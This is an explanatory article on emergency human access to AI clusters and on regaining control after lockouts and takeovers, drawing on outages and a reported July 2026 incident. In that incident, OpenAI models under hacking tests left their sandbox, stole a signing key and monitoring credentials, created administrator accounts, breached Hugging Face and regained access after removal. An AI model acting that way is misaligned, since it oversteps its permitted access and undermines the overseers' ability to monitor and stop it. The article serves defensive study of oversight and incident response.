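# Emergency human access to AI computing clusters when normal credentials fail

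## What is emergency access to an AI computing cluster?

Emergency access to an AI computing cluster is a route that the operator prepares in advance so that authorised people can reach the cluster when the normal route is unusable or untrusted. A cluster is a large group of servers that share work such as training a language model or answering its users' questions. The people who run it usually work remotely, through accounts, cryptographic keys and networks, any of which can fail or be compromised. Emergency access is one form of override, which is any means by which authorised people can regain control of a system or stop it, whatever state its normal controls are in. Cutting the power is also an override, although it involves no signing in.

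### The layers of a cluster

The top layer is the identity provider, the service that checks who users are and lets them into other systems. An outside organization often runs it. For example, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI clusters, lets customers connect an external identity provider to their clusters. The layer below is usually a jump host, a gateway machine that administrators pass through to reach the cluster. In the administration guide for its own cluster design, NVIDIA treats the jump host as part of the customer's corporate IT, not part of the cluster. An administrator may therefore depend on two services that the cluster's staff do not run.

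The control plane is the software engineers use to configure the cluster and start and stop its jobs. Two common choices are Kubernetes and Slurm, and some clusters run both. In Kubernetes, a program called the API server receives every request, a database called etcd stores all the API server's data, a scheduler assigns work to servers, and an agent on each server, the kubelet, keeps that work running. Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, has a simpler structure. SUSE's *Slurm* describes one control program that schedules jobs, another program on each compute server that launches them, and an optional standby controller.

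Programs, like people, need credentials, and the cluster must store them. Kubernetes keeps the credentials of its automated accounts in objects called Secrets, which are stored with the API server's other data. Operators can put their most valuable keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them.

A cluster also has servers and their accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA's reference architecture for the DGX SuperPOD (2025) has 72 GPUs in a rack, spread over 18 compute trays. Eight racks make a unit of 576 GPUs rated at 1.2 megawatts, and the design extends to 128 racks with 9,216 GPUs and beyond.

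Each server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can monitor the server, restart it and reinstall its software, even when the server is off. The BMCs are connected to an out-of-band network, a management network meant to keep working when the main network fails. In NVIDIA's design, this network also connects to the switches, the storage and the rack power units. The lowest layer consists of the power supply, with eight power shelves per rack, and a link to the building management system, which manages the data centre's plant equipment.

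### One sign-in, and what can interrupt it

An engineer's request to stop a faulty job on a Kubernetes cluster has to pass two checks. Authentication verifies the engineer's identity, and authorisation decides whether the engineer may stop the job. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, explains this distinction for engineers building such systems.

The engineer first signs in to the identity provider, which returns a signed token that contains the engineer's identity and the token's expiry time. A command-line tool on the engineer's laptop sends the token to the API server with the request. The API server checks the signature, then the expiry time, then whether the engineer is allowed to stop this job. If all three checks pass, it records the change and the kubelets on the affected servers shut the job down.

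According to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*, the API server can validate a user's token without contacting the identity provider, because the token carries all the necessary information. If the identity provider fails, engineers who have recently signed in can keep working until their tokens expire, but then they lose access even though the cluster is healthy. Nobody can revoke a token early, so a stolen one also works until it expires. The same guidance therefore recommends that tokens last only a few minutes. Kubernetes also accepts certificates signed by the cluster's own certificate authority, with no identity provider involved. Certificates are therefore an obvious basis for emergency access, and the authority's signing key needs close protection.

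If the jump host fails, an engineer with a valid token has no way to send it to the cluster.

If the control plane fails, the job keeps running and the engineer can no longer stop it by ordinary means. According to Kubernetes' *Monitoring, Logging, and Debugging*, nobody can start, update or stop work after an API server crash, but existing work should continue normally unless it depends on the API server. Slurm jobs should also keep running properly when the controller is down, Michael Hinton of Slurm's support team wrote in reply to a support ticket from Sveinsson (2018), *How to configure a Backup controller*. Google Cloud's analysis of a damaged etcd database similarly found that managing workloads may be disrupted, but running them is not if they do not rely on the control plane. If the API server loses all its stored data, it cannot restart until someone recovers or rebuilds that data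 by hand, and the kubelets keep the same programs running in the meantime.

The lower layers fail differently. If the store of secrets is unavailable, programs that already hold their credentials can keep running, but new ones may be unable to start. If a single server shuts down, its work stops, though Kubernetes can start replacement copies elsewhere if the operator has configured it to. This helps after a hardware fault but can hinder someone trying to end a job by switching off servers one at a time. Losing the management network does not immediately affect running work, but the operator can no longer restart or reinstall machines remotely and may have to send people into the building. A power failure stops everything it reaches, including the control plane if that shares the supply.

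### Lockout and takeover

In a lockout, the rightful operators cannot get in, usually because of a fault or a mistake. OpenAI had one on 11 December 2024. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), a new monitoring service overloaded the API servers in most of the company's large Kubernetes clusters. Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m., and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. They needed to remove the new service, but that required the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. Running work should have survived, but the company's services relied on the control plane to find one another on the network. Stored addresses hid this problem at first, then expired over the next 20 minutes.

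The engineers simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the administrative interface to keep new requests from piling up, and added capacity to the API servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after the diagnosis. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no mechanism for reaching the API server under such load and promised to build break-glass access, which is powerful access reserved for emergencies.

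In a takeover, someone or something unauthorised holds administrator rights, whether or not the operators can still get in. The intruder may be an outsider with stolen credentials, an employee acting without permission, or software. Unlike an override for a lockout, which only has to let authorised people in, an override for a takeover must also keep the intruder out. It must do this while the operators are unsure which of their own tools they can rely on.

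The accounts are suspect because the intruder may control some of them or have created new ones. The logs are suspect too. Barrett and colleagues point out that a record that an administrator opened an interactive session does not usefully show what the administrator then did, and that a knowledgeable insider can get around many session-recording tools. Messages among responders may also leak. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and other Google engineers, asks what staff should do if an attacker is listening to their usual chat service. It also cautions that a hasty clean-up can alert an intruder that they have been noticed, a risk that does not arise when the cause is a broken update.

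A measure that prevents a lockout can make a takeover worse. For example, when the service that validates credentials goes down, systems can "fail open", skipping the check and admitting requests anyway. Joyner and colleagues accept that this avoids lockout and simplifies recovery, but they call it dangerous because it removes the protection just when an attacker may have caused the outage. They prefer to give each server its own copy of the latest list of revoked credentials, so that it can keep refusing those credentials without the central service.

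The two conditions can also occur together. An intruder with enough rights could use the revocation system to cancel the credentials the operators need. Joyner and colleagues describe a remedy in which every server rejects any update that would revoke that server's own credentials. They reckon that at least half the machines would then still function after any single malicious update, giving the defenders working machines from which to begin recovery.

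### Seeing, administering and stopping

People may want emergency access to see what is happening, to regain administrative control, or to stop the machines. These aims require different rights and often different equipment. OpenAI's engineers could see what was happening within minutes but lacked administrative control.

Seeing what the cluster is doing requires the fewest privileges, since a responder who can only read measurements and logs can do little damage. In a takeover, it is also the aim most exposed to deception. A reading from the baseboard management controller (BMC) or the power equipment may be more trustworthy than one from software that the intruder could have altered.

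Regaining administration is harder because the operator must again be able to change the system and trust the results. In NVIDIA's design, the head nodes, which manage the other servers, hold the system images that supply every other machine's software. This makes it easier to recover from an ordinary fault. But if an intruder has altered the images, reinstalling from them would spread the alteration, so the operator has to establish a clean source first.

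Stopping a cluster requires less trust in software than either of the other two options, at least if people do it by cutting power or disconnecting cables. But training jobs save their progress in checkpoints, files that can be terabytes in size and that NVIDIA describes as infrequent, so an abrupt stop loses the work done since the last one. It also erases whatever was in memory, which investigators might have wanted, and cuts off the model's users. Someone still has to regain administrative control before the cluster is safe to switch back on.

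### Five tests for an emergency route

Emergency access must first be independent of whatever has failed. An emergency credential that depends on the company's single sign-on is useless when single sign-on is down, so Joyner and colleagues rule out such credentials unless the operator can substitute a version with very few dependencies. Independence is easy to overestimate. NVIDIA's out-of-band network has its own switches close to the servers, but further up it shares a pair of aggregation switches with the storage and main management networks, and its traffic is separated from theirs only by configuration. A fault in that pair could cut off both the normal and emergency routes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards thought to be independent.

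An emergency access route must also resist misuse, because anything that bypasses the normal checks attracts attackers. Joyner and colleagues warn against special accounts, such as those for senior staff, that are exempt from the revocation system. Operators can restrict who may use a route, raise an alert at every use, require two people to act together, or keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM).

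These two requirements conflict when the operator chooses how long a credential should last. Suppose an emergency credential expires after 12 hours and the service that renews it goes down for a day. Responders lose access halfway through the outage. A credential that lasts a year would still work, but a thief who copied it could use it for up to a year unless the operator noticed the theft and cancelled the credential on every server. Joyner and colleagues favor a lifetime longer than any outage the operator expects, and they explicitly accept the added security risk. That seems right for lockouts, but for takeovers it is acceptable only if the credential has other protections.

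Access to the whole cluster matters because clusters are so large. NVIDIA's 9,216-GPU design has 2,304 compute trays, so a method that works on one tray at a time may be useful for repairs but not as an override. Responders can extend their access in stages, though. Google places self-contained emergency services on racks in different regions so that responders can repair whatever they can reach and work outwards from there.

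Speed here means the time from the decision to act until the action takes effect, including any time spent finding a second approver or driving to a building. In OpenAI's case, the first cluster recovered 80 minutes after the diagnosis. A delay of that length is much more serious when an intruder is copying a model than when a chatbot is down.

The last part of emergency access is rehearsal, which tests whether the route works. A route that looks sound on a diagram may still fail because a certificate has expired or because nobody on shift remembers how to use it. Joyner and colleagues observe that people, more than technology, may make such tools ineffective. They recommend instructions that staff can find under stress and a fixed maximum time between exercises. Google reduced what responders have to remember by adding an emergency mode to the Chrome browser extensions that its engineers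 already use for remote access. An emergency drill on a small copy of a cluster could also mislead. OpenAI had tried its monitoring service on a test cluster and found nothing wrong, because the problem appeared only above a certain cluster size.

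## How can an operator lose control of its own cluster?

A takeover usually starts with something minor, such as one engineer's password or a key that a single program uses, and rarely with administrator rights. The intruder then gains more rights on the system than its owner granted, which security engineers call privilege escalation. Software flaws make some of this possible, and an operator cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported. But operators decide how to arrange their credentials, and that largely determines whether they lose a single job or the whole cluster to one theft.

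### How one stolen credential grows

Operators often let many programs share one credential because that is easier than managing thousands of separate ones. Anyone who steals it from one program can reach everything it gives access to. The logs are also less useful, since they record the credential but not which program used it. Staff may hesitate to cancel it because that would interrupt every program that relies on it. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the July 2026 incident, many jobs in its research environment shared one login to an internal service that supplied software packages.

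An account with standing administrator rights holds them all the time, even when nobody is doing work that needs them. If staff instead have to request these rights for each task, someone who steals their credentials has to request them too, and the request can raise an alert or need a colleague's approval. The worst combination is a shared credential with standing rights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had one in the same incident. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a single shared credential belonged to the built-in Kubernetes group that has unrestricted rights over a cluster.

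The store that holds programs' credentials is another weak point. One guarded store is better than copies scattered through configuration files, but it becomes a liability if a single account can read all of it. In July, the AI models involved read 956 secrets from one such service at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Those credentials are especially worrying because staff rely on the tool to follow an intruder's movements.

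### Why deleting the intruder's accounts is not enough

The most valuable thing an intruder can take is a signing key, which a service uses to issue credentials. Systems such as Kubernetes trust a token because of its signature, so whoever holds the key can create credentials with any name, rights and expiry time.

An intruder who has the signing key can regain access even after staff delete every administrator account the intruder created, because the key lets them immediately issue themselves a new credential. They can even issue it in the name of a real administrator, whose account staff are unlikely to delete, so that the logs appear to show a colleague at work. In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key in much this way to read government email.

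OpenAI's models took a signing key for the package service on 13 July. On 19 July, agents (programs in which a model acts by itself over many steps) running a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI observed that agents that could create new credentials did not need to keep a hidden program running on the system. A search for malicious software could therefore have found nothing while the intruders could still regain access at any time.

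The remedy for a stolen signing key is to create a new key and make every system reject the old one. This also cancels every legitimate credential signed with the old key, possibly including those of the people doing the repair. An operator without a separate way in can lock itself out while responding to a takeover, so an emergency credential should not depend on the same key as everyday ones. Operators also have to act on suspicion. OpenAI's key had been exposed for six days before the alert that led staff to investigate. If an intruder has had administrator rights on a machine that holds a signing key, it is safest to assume they copied it.

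### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI models gained administrator rights in parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had not intended the models to leave the test environment.

Most of the public evidence about the response comes from OpenAI. The company invited METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the models' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), does not cover OpenAI's investigation process, OpenAI's planned remedies, or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after the attack on Hugging Face. So nobody independent has published a check of the dates and times that follow. More evidence may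 emerge, because Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

The first missed chance came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know the channel existed or how much it mattered.

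On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders correctly traced it to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A test that asks models to attack software will set off security alarms even when it goes to plan, which may be why this alert looked harmless. The staff had the information and the means to stop the run, but they had no rule that a run must stop unless staff can show that the alert is a false alarm.

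Late on 4 July, the models used the package service so heavily that it became unavailable. Responders who were restoring it on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator rights. They took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. Staff also removed the shared credential from new jobs and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

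Staff quickly and thoroughly repaired the package service and cleared out the models' foothold. But they restarted the models when the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the models had found another flaw and were back on the internet. Staff had treated the incident as a fault in the package service, when the cause was the behaviour of the models using it.

OpenAI's agents then breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that unidentified AI agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only about a week after the breach.

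The alert that finally led to a full response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, and much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in between. OpenAI's timeline lists the 956 secrets at 14:43, and the models gained administrator rights over a research cluster later that afternoon. At 16:48 an agent created another administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. It is unclear how much of the delay was spent understanding the alert and how much was spent stopping the tests.

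In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, shut down six groups of programs that the models had started on the cluster, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. During the day they blocked the hacking test from running anywhere, cut off outbound network access for research jobs, and blocked those jobs from using the package service, which they later removed from the research environment.

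Responders reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. The full rebuild was justified because someone with administrator rights over a cluster can change almost anything in it, and staff could not be confident of finding every change.

Also on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had recovered and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised through this exchange that the two companies were dealing with the same incident.

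Stopping the models took longer than removing their accounts. By 23 July, staff had locked down the model family's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and reported that all work involving the family had stopped. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. OpenAI (2026) added in a 28 July update that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert and six days after the report that all work had stopped, staff found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. An operator can only shut down the copies it knows about, so any override requires an accurate list of what is running and where.

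Nothing in the public record shows that staff at either company were locked out. OpenAI's responders kept the rights they needed to delete accounts, block the test and rebuild the cluster, and the company reported no effect on the availability of its products. The incident is therefore weak evidence about emergency access, though it is strong evidence about slow decisions. The models were trying to pass a test, and locking out their operators would not obviously have helped them. A hostile intruder with the same rights over the cluster could have tried to remove the staff's permissions.

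### Hugging Face's response

An outside intruder, whose identity Hugging Face did not know, spread through several of its clusters over a weekend. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a fairly complete clean-up by Hugging Face staff. They closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. Staff also tightened the rules on what may run on the clusters and changed their alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

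Hugging Face's logs of the attack held more than 17,000 recorded actions, too many for staff to read quickly by hand, so they tried to analyze them with leading AI models hosted by other companies. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. Staff then finished in hours what they said would usually take days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company.

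Hugging Face's staff still had access to their own systems, but they lost a tool during an emergency because it depended on another company's rules. They recommend choosing and testing in advance a model that runs on the operator's own machines. That is sensible as long as some of those machines are beyond the intruder's reach. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider use of its models for security work. This may prevent the same refusal next time, but Hugging Face's use of those models would still depend on OpenAI's rules.

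### What OpenAI changed

All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend. In its August report, OpenAI said the most severe alerts from its new monitoring system now page staff around the clock. The system monitors the models' written reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Staff who receive a page may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also building a way to terminate tests automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time.

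The pause rule corrects the mistake of 27 June, provided staff class such an alert as severe. The activity that day was real, so nobody could have dismissed it as a false positive, and the run would have stopped two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. Automatic termination needs no action from staff, so it could still work during a lockout. But an intruder with administrator rights might be able to disable it, so the credentials for the termination system need to be kept outside the general store of secrets, which in July held credentials for the monitoring tool.

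OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the monitoring may work less well against behaviour that nobody has seen before.

OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, a decision that went badly wrong on 7 July. It also plans to bring its security and safety teams into one response process. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which OpenAI updated in September, acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. The company later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks, a problem that repairing the package service could not have fixed.

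OpenAI also slowed its research. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that the company had paused, for two weeks, one form of training for models meant for release and was still holding off on its largest planned training run. The reasons included the incident and an upcoming model's hacking ability. By 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring its models across most uses, including all internal uses that involve tools.

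Later in November, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping models. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) links it to an earlier alert that did not trigger the expected stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. With this fail-closed design, a fault in Control Room could interrupt a lot of research, but an intruder could not keep the models running simply by crashing it.

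Under these rules, a stop should take much less time than it did on 19 July. If staff had received a page at 12:03 and used the full 30 minutes before pausing, the models would have stopped at about 12:34, roughly two hours before the recorded theft of the 956 secrets. Staff would still have been in time if the page had taken another 30 minutes to reach them. Most of that interval is time for human judgement, so the 35 seconds hardly matter. Control Room also has a narrower purpose than a general override, because it can stop a model that misbehaves but would not remove a person who has stolen an administrator's password.

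### Two older takeovers

In June 2014, Code Spaces, a small company that hosted other firms' source code on Amazon's cloud, lost control of its systems to an intruder who resisted removal. Someone flooded its servers with traffic, and staff found that an intruder had access to the company's cloud control panel and was demanding money. When staff changed the passwords, the intruder, who had already created spare logins, noticed and began deleting everything accessible. According to the company's closing notice, staff recovered the panel, but by then the intruder had destroyed most of the company's data, machine configurations and backups. All of this took about 12 hours, and Code Spaces went out of business.

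The staff recognised the takeover and responded quickly, but the intruder could see their first step and keep access despite it. Their backups were no help because the intruder could delete them from the same control panel. This was a common-cause failure, since the intruder could use one set of stolen rights to disable both the service and the means of restoring it.

In May 2020, supercomputing centres in several European countries, including Britain, Germany and Switzerland, closed their machines to outside users after intruders stole login credentials. Supercomputers are a close parallel to AI clusters because many users sign in remotely to shared machines. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, and a key stolen at one can open an account at another, so the intruders were able to move between institutions. ARCHER, Britain's national academic supercomputer, was unavailable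 for more than a week. Its operators cancelled every password and login key, and required users to sign in with both a new key and a new password.

The closures shut out thousands of legitimate researchers while the administrators kept their access. That disruption was acceptable for a scientific service. A company whose customers depend on its models every minute would find it much harder to shut off access for a week, and might be tempted to cancel only the credentials it knew were stolen. That is risky when nobody knows how many credentials the intruder has.

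### In what order should staff revoke credentials?

These cases suggest that the order of the steps matters almost as much as their speed. Staff should first create a few new administrator credentials on machines the intruder has not reached. These credentials must not depend on any key that staff are about to replace, or the clean-up could lock them out.

The next step is to stop the intruder from acting, by ending their programs or cutting their network connection. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests on the evening of 19 July and removed most of the unauthorised accounts in the following hours. Code Spaces, by contrast, changed its passwords while the intruder could still use the control panel. OpenAI could stop its intruders by stopping their jobs, because they were programs running on its own machines. An operator can't stop a human intruder elsewhere this way, so it has to block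 every route they might use.

Staff can then replace the signing keys, end all open sessions and delete the unauthorised accounts, as close to simultaneously as possible. If they delete the accounts first, an intruder with a key can make more. Next, staff can replace the secrets that the intruder could have read, starting with those that give the most access, such as the credentials for backups, the secret store and monitoring tools. They should send new secrets only to machines that they have rebuilt or otherwise have reason to trust, since a new password sent to a compromised machine may go straight to the intruder.

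Preparing all this takes time, during which the intruder may be copying data. If staff believe the intruder is copying a model's weights out of the cluster, they should cut the connection at once, even though the intruder will notice. If the intruder seems to be only looking around, a few hours of quiet preparation may be worth the risk.

### What the cases share

In all of these cases the intruders held credentials that the systems accepted as genuine, so checks on signatures and passwords gave no protection. Software flaws helped them get some of these credentials. In June, for example, OpenAI's package service issued a valid administrator credential in error. Stopping the intruders depended on people or monitoring tools noticing that a valid account was behaving strangely, and then on someone being willing to act.

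Administrators are not known to have been locked out for long in any of these cases. Code Spaces struggled for control of its panel and regained it, and the other operators seem to have kept their access throughout. The outcome depended on how much of value the intruder could reach with the stolen access rights in the meantime, which at Code Spaces was almost everything.

The repairs also went well beyond removing the intruder. ARCHER cancelled the credentials of people who had done nothing wrong, Hugging Face replaced secrets without evidence that anyone had stolen them, and OpenAI rebuilt an entire cluster. Each operator could do this because it still had a trustworthy way to administer its machines while it suspected everything else.

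## Why have emergency routes failed during outages?

Ordinary outages have tested emergency access much harder than the July 2026 takeovers did. In several large outages since 2021, a fault or a mistaken change stopped a service and also shut out the engineers who could repair it. The best-documented cases come from companies that run networks, but their engineers, like the staff of an AI cluster, rely on a sign-in service, a management network and a way into a locked building.

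### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

A private fibre-optic network called the backbone connects Facebook's data centres, and smaller sites link it to the public internet. According to Facebook's account, published the next day, the outage began during routine maintenance, when someone issued a command to check how much backbone capacity was available. The command unintentionally took down every backbone connection. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but the tool had a bug.

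The loss of the backbone caused a second failure. The smaller sites also house Facebook's name servers, which translate web addresses such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses of machines. If these servers cannot reach the data centres, they stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet. This rule is sensible when one site has a bad connection, but the loss of the backbone triggered it at every site at once. The name servers were still running, but other computers could not find them, and so could not find Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. The services were down for about six hours.

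Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres in the normal way because the networks were down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had also stopped working because they needed name lookup, which had failed. The out-of-band network, intended as the backup, was down too, and Facebook's account doesn't explain why. In the commentary *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021), a network engineer guesses that the machines controlling access to the out-of-band network had to check logins with a central service that was itself unreachable.

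Facebook had no remote route left, so it sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are designed to be hard to enter, and the equipment inside is hard to modify even with physical access. Staff needed extra time to activate the secure procedures for entering the buildings and working on the machines. They could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only after that.

Facebook argued that this delay was worth accepting for much better security on every other day. That is reasonable for a social network with a working out-of-band route, since engineers would rarely need to visit. But on 4 October both remote routes failed together, so the slow entry mattered. An operator that accepts slow physical access should take more care to keep its remote routes separate.

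### Did the door badges fail?

The popular account that Facebook's engineers could not open their own doors comes from press reports. A New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, said some employees could not enter buildings and conference rooms because their digital badges had stopped working. Security engineers told the Times that they could not get to server areas to assess the outage. The article also cited an internal memo about a small team going to the company's data centre in Santa Clara, California, to try a manual reset.

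Facebook (now Meta) did not mention badges in its 2021 account of the outage. It confirmed only that entry was slow, which it blamed on deliberate security measures. SFist (2021) quoted one of the reporters behind the New York Times article on the badges, but also noted message-board posts from people claiming to work at Facebook who said their badges were fine. These reports could both be true if badges failed at some offices and worked at others. A failed badge at an office would not necessarily have delayed the repair, which took place in data centres.

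### Circular dependencies

Two systems have a circular dependency when each needs the other to start or be repaired. Many of the tools that Facebook's engineers would normally have used to fix name lookup needed name lookup to run. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) compares this to OpenAI's lockout of December 2024, when engineers needed the control plane to remove the software that was overloading it.

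OpenAI had a milder outage about two weeks before the December lockout. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024), a change on 25 November overwhelmed the control plane in three of the company's largest GPU clusters. Staff tried to move work out of those clusters by hand, but the unresponsive control plane made this harder. The disruption lasted about three hours, until OpenAI and its cloud provider added control-plane machines and reduced the number of worker machines. OpenAI then froze some kinds of infrastructure change, but a different change caused the December lockout.

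Such loops tend to accumulate, usually without anyone intending it, as teams build on their company's own services, which are convenient and usually reliable. At Google in 2012, for example, restarting a failed password manager required a card from a safe whose combination was stored in that password manager. In February 2017, a fault in Google's login system signed millions of users out of their devices and services, and full recovery took about 12 hours. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recall in *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering* that teams had expected to manage the incident over Google's own chat and video services, which relied on those logins.

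### The Rogers outage of July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, had the most thoroughly documented failure of this kind. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an outside review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The review provides an account besides the company's own, although Rogers supplied most of the information.

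At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, during an upgrade, Rogers staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers. Within 15 minutes the routers were overloaded and crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call 911. Rogers restored service gradually until about 7 a.m. the next day.

Rogers' management network ran over the central network that had just failed, so remote staff could not use it. The company had not given its network operations centre or other critical sites a backup link from another provider. Staff reached the operations centre 2 hours and 7 minutes after the outage began, but Xona Partners could not establish when they reached the other sites.

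Staff also had trouble talking to each other because most of them used Rogers for phone and internet service. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company began sending SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites. It was still sending out staff with needed resources late that day.

Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause of the Rogers outage, more than half its length. They could not at first read the error logs on the failed routers, and Rogers had made several changes that night, so they did not know which one to reverse. Early on, they focused on the wrong equipment. Once they identified the cause, they made the repair methodically. Even a read-only emergency route to those logs might therefore have saved more time than a faster way of making changes.

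Rogers has since built a physically separate management network, connected its operations centre and other critical sites through outside providers, and given everyone on its incident teams a backup means of communication. It also set limits to stop routing information from overwhelming the central routers again. Xona Partners judged the measures satisfactory and suggested adding satellite links for the most important sites. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), which the regulator sent to Rogers that July, states that the company had confirmed carrying out all the measures.

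### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. It protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a network outage can cut its engineers off from the tools they need to repair the network.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare regularly sends to all its servers for detecting automated visitors. The file exceeded a fixed limit, which caused the software that routes customers' traffic to fail. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and every service had recovered by 17:06 (Prince, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, 2025). Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) gives a shorter figure for the main failure, about two hours and ten minutes.

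Cloudflare's sign-in product, Access, relied on the failed software. Most users who tried to sign in through it could not, but existing sessions kept working. Many customers also could not log in to the dashboard where they control their settings, because its login page used a Cloudflare bot-detection tool that was down. At 13:05, more than an hour and a half after the first errors, staff switched Access to an older version of the traffic software, which had the same fault but with milder effects.

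The 5 December outage was shorter, at 25 minutes, and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. It began when staff used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Cloudflare (2025) reported that staff were following the written procedure and had used the switch successfully in several earlier incidents. But they had never applied it to this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Servers returned error pages until staff reversed the change.

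Cloudflare acknowledged that in both outages its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, and that circular dependencies had sometimes slowed them further. It has not published how long this delayed them, though the delay in December cannot have been long.

### Repairing a fault that might be an attack

In November, Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's public status page went down at the same time. Another company hosted that page, and its failure was a coincidence. About 75 minutes into the Rogers outage, the company's chief technology officer called counterparts at two competitors and warned them about possible cyberattacks.

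Staff may have to use an emergency route before they know whether they are dealing with a lockout or a takeover, so it is also dangerous for emergency routes to fail open.

Restoring access can also cause a second failure. After Cloudflare fixed the file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard and reduced its availability for about 50 more minutes. OpenAI had a similar problem in December 2024, when many services tried to download what they needed at once and kept some clusters from recovering. Rogers avoided this by letting phones reconnect gradually, a lesson from its April 2021 outage. An emergency route that shares capacity with the ordinary one may become unusable again just as service returns.

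### How much protection does a second route add?

Suppose an operator has two ways into its cluster, and each is unusable 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year. If the failures are independent, both routes are down 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about 53 minutes a year.

If two routes each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from causes that disable both, shared causes take out both routes 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures affect each route separately 0.9% of the time, and they coincide 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of the time. Both routes are therefore down about 0.11% of the time, or roughly nine and a half hours a year. That is about eleven times as long as if all the failures were independent, even though each route fails no more often.

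| Share of each route's failures that disable both | Time both are down | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| One twentieth | 0.06% | 5 |
| One tenth | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| One half | 0.50% | 44 |

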